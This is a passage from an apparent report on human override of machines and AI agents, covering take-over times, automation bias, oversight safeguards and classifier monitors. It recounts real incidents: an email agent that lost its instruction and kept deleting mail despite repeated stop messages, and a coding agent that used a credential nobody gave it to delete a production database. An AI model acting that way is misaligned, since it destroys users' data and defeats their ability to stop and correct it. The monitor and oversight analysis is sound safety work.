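A person who approves a faulty proposal, or never reads it, can still stop the action once it has begun. How much this helps depends on the override latency, the time from the start of a wrong action until a human override takes effect. This time has five parts, because the operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand the problem, decide what to do and send a command, and the command then has to take effect.

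For a machine that keeps repeating a mistake, the harm is roughly

harm ≈ r × L + U

Here L is the latency, r is the harm per second from the machine's reversible actions, and U is the irreversible harm. U may grow while the operator reacts, or a single action may cause all of it in the first second.

The same latency has very different results at different speeds. The speeds in this table are only examples:

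| Machine | Speed | After 3 seconds | After 30 seconds | After 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search robot in the wrong corridor | 0.2 metres a second | 0.6 metres | 6 metres | 36 metres |
| Car at 120 km/h | 33 metres a second | 100 metres | 1 kilometre | 6 kilometres |
| Agent deleting the wrong records | 50 records a second | 150 records | 1,500 records | 9,000 records |

After three minutes, the robot needs another three to drive back, so its team loses six minutes. The distance the car travels does no harm until the car reaches an obstacle, when nearly all of the harm happens at once and belongs in U. The driver's latency must therefore be shorter than the time left before the car reaches the obstacle, which researchers call the time budget.

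The agent does harm from the first second. The company can restore the 9,000 records if it has copies. Otherwise, they all belong in U. At this speed, the agent would delete all 40,000 records in the customer table in a little over 13 minutes.

The five parts rarely take similar amounts of time. Suppose the employee looks at the agent's log every four minutes, so that a deletion starting at a random moment goes unnoticed for two minutes on average. She then needs 20 seconds to understand the log, five to decide and three to send a command, which takes effect two seconds later. The latency is 150 seconds, and the agent deletes 7,500 records. A command that took effect instantly would save 100 of them, while looking at the log twice as often would save 3,000. These times are invented, but the long delays in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment also came from problems the operator hadn't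 noticed.

Pausing an agent usually does little harm, so its supervisor can stop it first and work out afterwards what it was doing. A driver can't do the same on a motorway, where a car that stops endangers everyone behind it.

### Drivers taking back control

The most thorough measurements of how fast people take over from a machine come from automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time ran from the moment the car asked for help, or something dangerous happened on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h covers about 91 metres. Averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment where the car counted down from 60 seconds, so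 the drivers had no reason to hurry.

Many of the studies compared two conditions directly. The average differences show what slows drivers down and what speeds them up:

| Condition | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 seconds |
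| Looking at something else, with hands free | +0.29 seconds |
| Being able to expect the request | −0.54 seconds |
| A request from the car instead of none | −0.58 seconds |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 second |
| A sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, expected requests and the type of signal are less certain, because each comes from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect.

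Drivers took longer to take over when they had more time to do so. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the ability to react quickly from the motivation to do so. A driver with ten seconds to spare may check the mirrors and adjust her position before she touches the wheel, and she is probably right to. Take-over time can therefore reflect how urgent the situation was rather than how quickly the driver could react.

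The 2.72-second average from these studies is a poor guide to the full override latency. The car nearly always told drivers when to take over, so they rarely had to notice the need themselves. An agent deleting the wrong records seldom raises an alarm, because it hasn't detected its mistake. The studies also left out drivers who never reacted, so the true average is probably longer.

An average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the most likely to crash. Where the average time was longer, individual times also varied more. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment in which drivers under no pressure took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take over. A designer who allowed only the average time would leave many of them too little.

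### Regaining control and controlling well

A driver who has put her foot on the brake has regained control of the car but may not yet be driving it well. Zhang and colleagues point to several experiments in which people with a heavy mental workload or little time reacted fast but braked or steered dangerously hard. According to an earlier review they describe, drivers given more time took over more slowly but did it better, and anything under seven seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver. Zhang and colleagues conclude that engineers shouldn't necessarily aim for fast take-overs, and would prefer cars to detect trouble earlier so that drivers have enough time.

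The employee can regain control of the database more easily than a driver can regain control of a car, because she only has to stop the agent. Controlling the database well takes longer, because she has to find out which records the agent changed, which changes it left half finished, and what her colleagues have done with those records since. This could take hours, and a faster stop command would shorten it only by leaving her fewer changes to examine.

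A slow communication link makes good control difficult even for an operator who has been in charge all along. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) describes an experiment in which ten people drove a mobile robot remotely with delays of up to 500 milliseconds. They became noticeably slower and less accurate at delays of 200 to 300 milliseconds. Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 people with delays of up to 900 milliseconds and found that performance held steady up to 300 milliseconds.

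People tolerate much longer delays when they can work at their own pace. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study related to remote surgery, puts the limit at 1.5 to 2 seconds. Beyond 1.5 seconds, participants moved a little and then paused, like the undersea operators. This kept them accurate but made them slow. When the experimenters set the pace, accuracy fell sharply, and some participants couldn't finish within the 90 seconds allowed.

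A slow network link can make remote driving fail even without slow human reactions. In the simulations for *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026), an automatic controller reliably kept a vehicle in its lane when the camera picture was up to 150 milliseconds old. Between 150 and 225 milliseconds, it began to fail in most runs, and delaying its commands as well worsened its performance. Someone taking over a moving vehicle through a slow link may therefore do better to order it to stop than to steer it.

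### The OpenClaw inbox

A fast link doesn't help if the machine ignores the command. This happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who directs work on AI safety and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. She was running OpenClaw on a Mac mini and sending it messages from her phone. Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw as an open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer and can manage email, run programs and connect to chat services.

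Yue first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, according to Ahmed's (2026) Fortune article, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. It behaved well there, so she gave it her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which shortens the history of a long session. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue explains that the agent lost her instruction during compaction.

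The agent began deleting emails. Her screenshots show that at 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop and not do anything, and at 6:03, in capitals, to stop. The agent went on issuing commands. One, which it had labelled the "nuclear option", was meant to delete everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep.

Yue wrote that she had to run to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the computer.

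Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

Nobody has published exactly when the deletion began and ended, but the four messages span about three minutes, so the latency was probably longer than that. Yue had noticed the problem by 6:00 and was giving orders about a minute later. Most of the known delay came after that, because the orders she sent from her phone never took effect. If the agent was deleting 100 emails a minute, an order that worked at 6:01 would have saved at least 200.

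OpenClaw had a stop command. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that other users told Yue the program would have recognised a plain "stop". Her orders contained other words, so they apparently reached the language model as ordinary messages. Yue called the episode a rookie mistake, but the design was also at fault because it required an alarmed user to remember the right word.

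The developers soon added more phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026), and the program now accepts punctuation after a phrase. The current list in OpenClaw's *FAQ* includes all three of Yue's orders.

A stop phrase still works only if the message contains nothing else. "Stop deleting my emails" isn't on the list, so by default the agent would receive it at its next step and would have to interpret it correctly. A user can change this setting so that any new message aborts the current run, which is safer for someone who may be in a hurry. Programs the agent has started in the background are harder to stop, because the FAQ tells users to ask the agent itself to end them.

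### A production database deleted in nine seconds

Two months later, an agent at a small company, PocketOS, did its damage before anyone could have sent a command to stop it. PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account of what happened on Friday 24 April 2026.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane writes that the coding tool Cursor was running the model Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in a test environment. The agent found credentials that didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It looked for a credential that would allow the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. The company had created this credential to manage web addresses, without realising that it also allowed deletions. With a single request,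 the agent deleted the live production database, which customers relied on, and the backups stored in the same volume.

Crane gives the time as nine seconds but doesn't specify what that includes. Railway's system carried out the request immediately, so anyone who wanted to prevent the deletion had to act before the agent sent the request. Nine seconds is therefore probably the most anyone had, and the useful time may have been much shorter.

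A driver can often react in three seconds, but only because the car warns her. Nobody at PocketOS had a warning. To stop the agent, someone would have had to be reading its output and realise that a long identification code referred to the live database. According to the agent's later explanation, it had itself assumed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, though a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence. The agent's search for a credential was an earlier sign of trouble, but Crane doesn't report how long it lasted.

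Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is fast for a person but much longer than the nine seconds the deletion took. If the agent had made the same deletion through Railway's dashboard, the web page that people normally use, the system would have waited 48 hours before destroying anything. Crane's response would then have been fast enough to save the database.

Railway applied this delay only to deletions made through its dashboard. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee told another customer, who had lost data on 13 April, that deletions through the API, the interface through which programs send commands, had no grace period. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the PocketOS deletion, confirms this. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and also delays the deletion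 of backups.

At first, PocketOS could restore only a three-month-old backup. When people arrived on Saturday to collect rental cars, the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, which reversed the deletion but not Saturday's disruption, so the disruption belongs in U.

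### Making a late override sufficient

When people can't react quickly enough, designers can still limit what happens before anyone reacts. Abdelwahab advises making destructive actions slow and recovery fast. Different safeguards do this by reducing r, L or U, and each has gaps.

**Rate limits** reduce r. If the database accepted only one deletion a second, the agent would delete 150 records during the employee's latency of 150 seconds, instead of 7,500. But a legitimate job that deleted 40,000 records would then take 11 hours instead of 13 minutes. A better rule might let the agent delete the first 100 at full speed and then pause until someone has looked at them.

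An ordinary rate limit, which Crane complains Railway lacked, wouldn't have helped, because the agent needed only one request. The limit has to apply to the amount of data an action affects as well as to the number of actions.

**A stop command that doesn't depend on the agent** reduces the last part of L. Yue eventually used one when she killed the processes on the Mac mini, but she had to run to the computer to do it. A command she could send from her phone would be better, and OpenClaw's slash commands come close to this. According to OpenClaw's *Slash commands*, a separate program called the Gateway handles them, so the language model doesn't have to read or obey them.

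Such a command prevents further actions, but it may not stop one that is already under way. Even machines with a priority stop signal have this limit. tl-elliptec's *The stop() command*, documentation for motor-control software, explains that the stop signal jumps ahead of other commands but can't interrupt a movement to a set position. At PocketOS, killing the agent a moment after it had sent the request would not have stopped the deletion, because Railway was by then handling it.

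**Revoking credentials** also works without the agent's cooperation. The agent may keep running, but the database rejects its next request. Whoever revokes the credential has to know which one the agent is using. PocketOS would have had trouble with this, because its agent had found a credential that nobody had given it. If the agent shares an employee's account, revoking its access also locks the employee out when she needs to inspect the damage. Giving each agent a separate account avoids this.

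Limiting what a credential allows also helps. Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have done so. Crane writes that every Railway credential gave full access, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but Railway's setup process didn't make the choice clear. In either case, the easiest option gave the agent far more access than its task required. Railway's newer connection for AI tools uses credentials that expire quickly, which limits how long a forgotten one stays dangerous but would do little against an agent that needs only nine seconds.

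**Staged execution**, which includes Safin and Balta's write staging, keeps U at zero until somebody applies the changes, so latency hardly matters before then. In Railway's dashboard, for example, a user can review a list of proposed changes and discard some before any take effect. Staging gives no protection once the user applies the changes, or if the agent can reach the same data another way, as it could at Railway through the API.

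**A holding period** gives people time to undo a deletion. The system treats the data as deleted but keeps it for a fixed time. This resembles a veto window, but it comes after the action and is long enough for people to discover a mistake from its effects. Its length should therefore depend on the slowest plausible discovery. If an agent deletes a database at six on a Friday evening, a 48-hour holding period ends at six on Sunday evening, and a firm that is closed at weekends could lose the data permanently before anyone is back at work. Even during the holding period, the firm's customers may be unable to use its service until somebody reverses the deletion.

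Snapshots are copies of the data at a given moment, and rollback means restoring one. Rollback can help however late the override is, as long as a good copy still exists. But it also erases colleagues' later changes, as with the merged father and son. With one snapshot a night, undoing a late-afternoon mistake could erase a whole department's work for the day. Hourly snapshots reduce the loss to an hour or less if someone notices the mistake quickly. If nobody notices until the next day, the company has to choose between losing a day of good changes and picking out the bad ones by hand. The snapshots also have to be stored where the agent can't delete them, unlike PocketOS's ordinary backups.

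Most of these safeguards work only inside systems that the company controls. If an agent emails a customer's payment history to the wrong person, the company can restore its database and revoke the agent's credentials, but the recipient still has the email. The company may recover a payment only if the bank or the recipient agrees to return it. The company can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, or have the agent write drafts for someone else to send. Once a message is sent, the company can only send a correction or ask the recipient to delete it.

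## Operator overtrust

Safeguards such as holding periods depend on somebody noticing mistakes, and an employee who has come to rely on her agent may not be looking for them. Overtrust means relying on a machine more than its performance warrants. It overlaps with the narrower ideas of complacency and automation bias.

Complacency is checking a machine's work too little. Automation bias is the tendency to let the machine's output replace one's own examination of the evidence. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error. In errors of commission, people follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary information. In errors of omission, they miss a problem that the machine failed to detect.

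Suppose an agent merges customer records and marks doubtful pairs in yellow. If the employee stops opening the unmarked pairs, she is complacent, even in a week when all of them are correct. If an unmarked pair wrongly combines the records of a father and son, and she misses it because it wasn't yellow, she has made an error of omission. If the agent recommends that merge and she approves it even though the screen shows two different dates of birth, she has made an error of commission. She did open the record that time, so telling her to check more often might not have helped.

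Operators can rely too much on an agent without having a high opinion of it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permission requests, suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than from growing trust. Warning these operators that agents make mistakes would probably change little, because they may already know it.

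### Why reliable machines get less checking

The rarer a machine's errors are, the less a person gains by looking for them. Suppose the employee takes 15 seconds to check a merge, spots 80 percent of the bad ones, and needs two hours to fix any she misses. If one merge in 200 is bad, each check saves her 29 seconds on average, more than the check takes. At one in 1,000, it saves her less than six seconds. Checking saves time overall only if more than about one merge in 384 is bad.

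Someone who stops checking a sufficiently reliable agent is complacent only if the checks would have been worth the time they took. That depends heavily on how much time a missed error is assumed to waste. An estimate of two hours is far too low for an error she can never fix.

She also has to guess the error rate from experience. If one merge in 200 is bad, there is a 61 percent chance that the first 100 are all good, and she could easily conclude that the agent doesn't make bad merges. Once she stops checking, she finds hardly any errors, which seems to confirm that she was right to stop.

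*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get so little practice at dealing with trouble.

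The classic experiment on complacency suggests that competing work contributes to it as much as dullness does. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people spent four half-hour sessions in a flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some of them, the system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For the rest, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

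After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using automation whose reliability kept changing. But when monitoring the automation was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of its reliability. They could evidently see the failures, but when they had other tasks, their attention was on steering and fuel. Someone who runs three agents while doing her own work is in much the same position.

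The steady group included people whose automation was consistently poor, so a low error rate can't be the whole explanation. Unchanging performance may itself encourage people to settle on a fixed amount of checking.

### An aid that was wrong twelve times in a hundred

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's 1999 paper on automation bias, which Skitka's NASA report describes in detail, measured how much such reliance harms performance. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when gauges went into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right.

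Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The figure of about 6 for people without the aid is inferred from the two groups' totals.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
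| Failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while people without it missed 3 percent of the same events, so general carelessness can't explain the misses. People with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions, and only one person followed none.

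Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented this difference as a warning about the spread of automation in cockpits. But students with the aid still did better overall, gaining about 11 correct responses where it was right and losing about six where it was wrong. If all mistakes are equally serious, the aid is worth having. It does more harm than good if a mistake on the 12 events it got wrong is more than about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on the other 88. That may be common in real work, where the situations a machine handles badly are often unusual ones.

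The students relied on the aid too much even though they underrated it. On average they estimated that it announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

### Following a robot through smoke

People can also overtrust a machine that has just failed in front of them. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which a robot guided each participant to a meeting room. Minutes later, a smoke alarm went off and the robot pointed the way out. All 26 participants followed it, although half had just seen it guide them badly.

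In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher controlled a robot that guided people through a building. In the version where it performed badly, the robot led people into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. The team then filled the hallway with artificial smoke. The robot, now lit up and pointing with white arms, directed people to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in by. The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that made mistakes.

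The main result is weaker evidence of overtrust than it sounds, because the back exit was real and a person might reasonably suppose that a machine labelled as an emergency guide had information on where the fire was. The result also doesn't show whether people would have followed a caretaker or an illuminated arrow just as readily. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave safely the way they had come in, which is much harder to defend as a sensible choice.

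The experiment gives designers reason to doubt that one bad experience will make operators careful. After a wrong merge, the employee may resolve to read everything, but then accept whatever fix the agent proposes when the billing system fails on the last day of the month.

### Training and expertise

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not overcome complacency. Automation bias occurs in teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it.

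A second study in Skitka's report supports most of this but suggests that one kind of training helps a little. It used the same flight task with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The experimenters told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions and another that they must. They told a third group to verify too, and explained automation bias and described both kinds of error to them. For half of the participants, "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

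The first group followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Explaining the bias therefore cut errors of commission by about a third, though people in that group still followed 43% of the wrong instructions on average. The order to verify, the word on the screen and the second person made no statistically reliable difference, and none of the measures reduced errors of omission.

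That last result is easy to understand, because people can check a wrong instruction but get no cue from a missing one. The second person, the co-pilot, might have done better without the multiplication problems that the experimenters assigned. But a colleague who countersigns an agent's actions between her own tasks is in a similar position.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's August 2026 article on auto mode reports by far the largest experiment on how people approve an AI agent's actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

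Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The auto mode classifier, the second AI model that reviews an agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused. The other figures in this table are calculated from these numbers.

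| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after they had seen 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The fall looks like fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures, because about 83 percent of testers approved the command even when it came early.

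The test environment may explain some of these approvals. A tester who approves a command that deletes files has nothing of her own to lose, and may assume that whoever built the environment made it safe. On her own project, she would have more reason to read the prompt. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual, so the test could either overstate or understate overtrust.

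Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment measures the group fairly precisely but can't distinguish a tester who never reads prompts from one who missed the danger in this one. Without a reported count of the harmless commands testers refused, it's also unclear whether those who refused the dangerous one had recognised it or were simply cautious. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, which suits the automatic reviewer, a classifier that has done much worse in outside tests with ambiguous requests.

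Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it published the result to argue for a change that lets its models work longer without interruption. Independent researchers should repeat the experiment on people's real projects. They would probably find a difference in the same direction, because testers would have had to be more than six times as careful to match the classifier on these commands.

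### When people catch more

People did much better in an experiment where bad actions were common and the prompts were in plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading her bank transactions to help with a trip budget. People who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6 percent of these overreaching actions.

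More than a third of the actions were bad, whereas the Claude Code testers saw only one bad action in a whole session. This difference is consistent with people checking less when errors are rare, although the people, tasks and prompts also differed. Some of the approvals weren't really lapses either. Thirty of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the share of bad actions they blocked rises to 68 percent.

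Yan also tested standing rules by having one group decide in advance whether the assistant could spend money, send or publish information, delete something and read private data. The options for each were "always," "never" and "ask." Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They then approved 67 percent of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent for people who decided on each action separately. Perhaps having written rules made them feel protected. Participants in every group reported a high degree of control, so their sense of control did not reflect how much they had stopped.

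People may be equally unaware of their own lapses with real agents. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports from an initial study of 12 people that users often don't realise their oversight has lapsed. Interviews and observation can miss what participants don't notice.

### Commands and plans

In ordinary use, people reject 3 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts and 39 percent of its plans. Anthropic takes the 3 percent rate as a sign that many users click without reading, but that rate alone isn't enough evidence because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of commands. The planted command is better evidence because the correct response to it was known.

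The 39 percent does show that users of the same product are willing to disagree with it. A plan is written in ordinary language and arrives before the work starts, when the user still has her goal in mind. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for something different, so some of those rejections are about taste rather than safety.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because users would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so reading it more carefully would not always reveal the danger.

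*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) looked at 15 agent systems and found that most ask for approval of individual commands or calls. An exception is the coding agent Devin, which asks the user to review its plan and later the finished code changes.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents gradually destroys the abilities people need to oversee them. This would be worse than fatigue from a long session, which should pass with a night's sleep.

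They argue that an overseer must follow a long, fast stream of actions, judge each one as an expert in the task would, and foresee its side effects, all while pursuing the goal for which she started the agent. These demands encourage shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Meanwhile, she does less of the underlying work herself, so her skills decline, and a beginner may never acquire them.

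Operator overtrust could create a feedback loop in training. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on people's approval. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour agents that produce confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careless approval even easier. This can happen without anyone intending it, because measures such as the approval rate can reward the wrong thing once people stop scrutinising what they approve.

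Much of the evidence is indirect. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi draw on older research into automation, self-reports from developers, and studies of people who use AI for tasks such as writing essays. These sources make a loss of skill plausible, but none of them measures whether people get worse at supervising agents after doing it for a year. The decline among Anthropic's testers happened within one session, so it is evidence of fatigue or habit, not of lost skill. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge by calling it "potential".

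Their remedies fall into six groups:

| Type of remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The overseer records her own decision before she sees the agent's |
| Design of decisions | The agent completes a unit of work and shows all its changes together |
| Monitoring of oversight | The organisation plants known errors and counts how many the overseer catches |
| Training | People regularly do the task without AI |
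| Scheduling | Overseers take breaks, change tasks and share long jobs in shifts |
| Design of roles | The overseer has the right expertise and doesn't benefit from approving |

In the older experiments, Skitka's participants ignored the word "Verify", so friction that amounts to a reminder probably won't work. Having the employee record a decision first is more promising, because she can't do it without looking at the two records. But this would take far too long for 900 merges, so she would have to save it for the few that matter most.

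Planted errors look especially useful. They show whether the overseer is still checking, which an approval log can't, and an organisation can give overseers who miss them a break or retraining. They also make errors less rare for the overseer. Bainbridge warns that artificially raising a computer's failure rate will make operators distrust it, but an organisation can avoid this by telling the overseer afterwards which errors it planted. The organisation should change only the text of the request, as Anthropic did, so that a careless approval does no damage.

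Testing overseers with planted errors is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi admit, and managers could use the results in performance reviews. Overseers would then have a reason to get good at spotting planted errors, which may not resemble the errors the agent makes.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise as they happen. This is a real difference, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Users might learn which kinds of action an agent gets wrong and concentrate on those, if they found out about enough of its mistakes.

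### Letting a machine do the checking

Anthropic responds to people's poor checking by giving the routine part to the classifier. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi accept a more limited version, in which software checks whatever requires no judgement and a person checks the rest. Software doesn't tire, and its developers can test it on thousands of dangerous commands before anyone depends on it.

It also saves people's attention for harder decisions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. The second can be less safe if routine questions use up the attention that a dangerous action needs. The paper supports this with a model of a reviewer who tires, not with tests on people.

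Asking people to review fewer actions may not improve their decisions. In one of Yan's groups, an AI model let eight of the 18 actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven excessive ones. Participants should have refused those seven, but they approved 46 percent of the excessive actions. The prompts described each action without recommending a decision, so people may not have realised that the model had singled it out. Explaining why it had done so might have helped, though the students who followed wrong instructions suggest that people would then tend to accept the model's view, whether or not it was right.

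People can't watch for rare faults, so engineers install an automatic alarm. Bainbridge asks who will notice when the alarm isn't working. Adding a second alarm to monitor the first doesn't solve the problem, because the second could also fail.

Anthropic's figures show how this could happen with agents. Testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5 percent, compared with nearly 15 percent of the dangerous commands it blocked. Having a person review the commands the classifier allowed would have added very little protection, even though these testers were not relying on a classifier. People who know that a classifier has already approved a command have less reason to read it. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous and the classifier caught 89 percent of those, only about one in 9,000 of the commands it allowed would be dangerous, and hardly anyone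 would keep looking for it.

So users' reliance does shift to the classifier. For obviously dangerous commands, that reliance is largely justified, because the classifier did far better than the people it replaces. It becomes overtrust when users also rely on the classifier in cases it handles badly, such as vague requests and harmful code hidden inside an ordinary script. Users may also give the agent riskier work because they believe it is being monitored.

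Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, takes roughly this position. He accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points to the 11 percent of dangerous commands it missed and wants more independent evidence about hostile instructions. His example is a malicious software package whose instructions look like a normal step in running a project's tests. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm, which limits the damage even if the agent, the classifier and the user all fail.

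People can still supervise the checker without reading every command. An employee could review a random sample of 50 merges that the checker had allowed each week. Assuming she recognised any bad merge she saw, she would have a 22 percent chance of finding one that week if one in 200 were bad. If a software change raised the rate to one in 20, her chance would be 92 percent. Sampling would thus catch a checker that had become much worse, but not the single merge of the father and son. It also requires a record of what the agent did, and only 20 percent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions.

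## Whether the findings carry over to AI agents in shared systems

Engineers developed sampling, approval and veto windows for machines other than AI agents, and most of the people in their experiments were pilots, drivers, drone operators and students. Whether the results apply to an employee whose agents work in a shared database depends on how much each result was due to the people and how much to the machine.

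The results may carry over to AI agents because they are largely about people. Someone approving an agent's command has similar limits on attention and reading speed to a pilot checking a flight computer. Mirsky and colleagues also call the choice between acting, asking and waiting an established problem in adjustable autonomy. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi think Bainbridge's irony applies to AI agents too, meaning that the more the agents do, the less prepared their operators are to step in.

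This argument supports the older warnings better than the older remedies. Hurried people overlook side effects they didn't ask for, and that probably has little to do with which machine causes them. A veto window, a time-out or a fan-out calculation also depends on the machine and its surroundings. Mirsky and colleagues warn that guarantees proved for a model may fail when an agent misreads language, lacks information or uses a tool with unexpected effects. The remedies rely on six premises:

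1. The person can see an error in time.
2. The override works, and people can bear or undo the damage done before it.
3. The designer knows the machine's failures well enough to set a level for each task.
4. The machine stays within the authority it was given.
5. One person, or a clear chain of command, has authority over everything the machine touches.
6. The members of a machine team fail independently.

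The robots in the older studies met most of these conditions, partly because the experimenters designed the tasks that way. Newer robots may not. The review *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) covers robots that run on language models, including some whose replies an experimenter approves before the robot speaks. This section compares AI agents with the older robots, which had a limited job in a limited place.

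### Seeing an error in time

An AI agent can read or change things outside itself only through tool calls, the commands that its software passes to other programs. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls these the sole channel between an agent and the systems it shares with others. If the software records every call, the company has a complete account of what the agent did. A robot's log is never complete, because a wheel can slip or a gripper can crush something without any sensor registering it. The employee can also ask her agent in ordinary English why it merged two customers' records, whereas the undersea operators had only a coarse picture that arrived seconds late and no way to ask questions.

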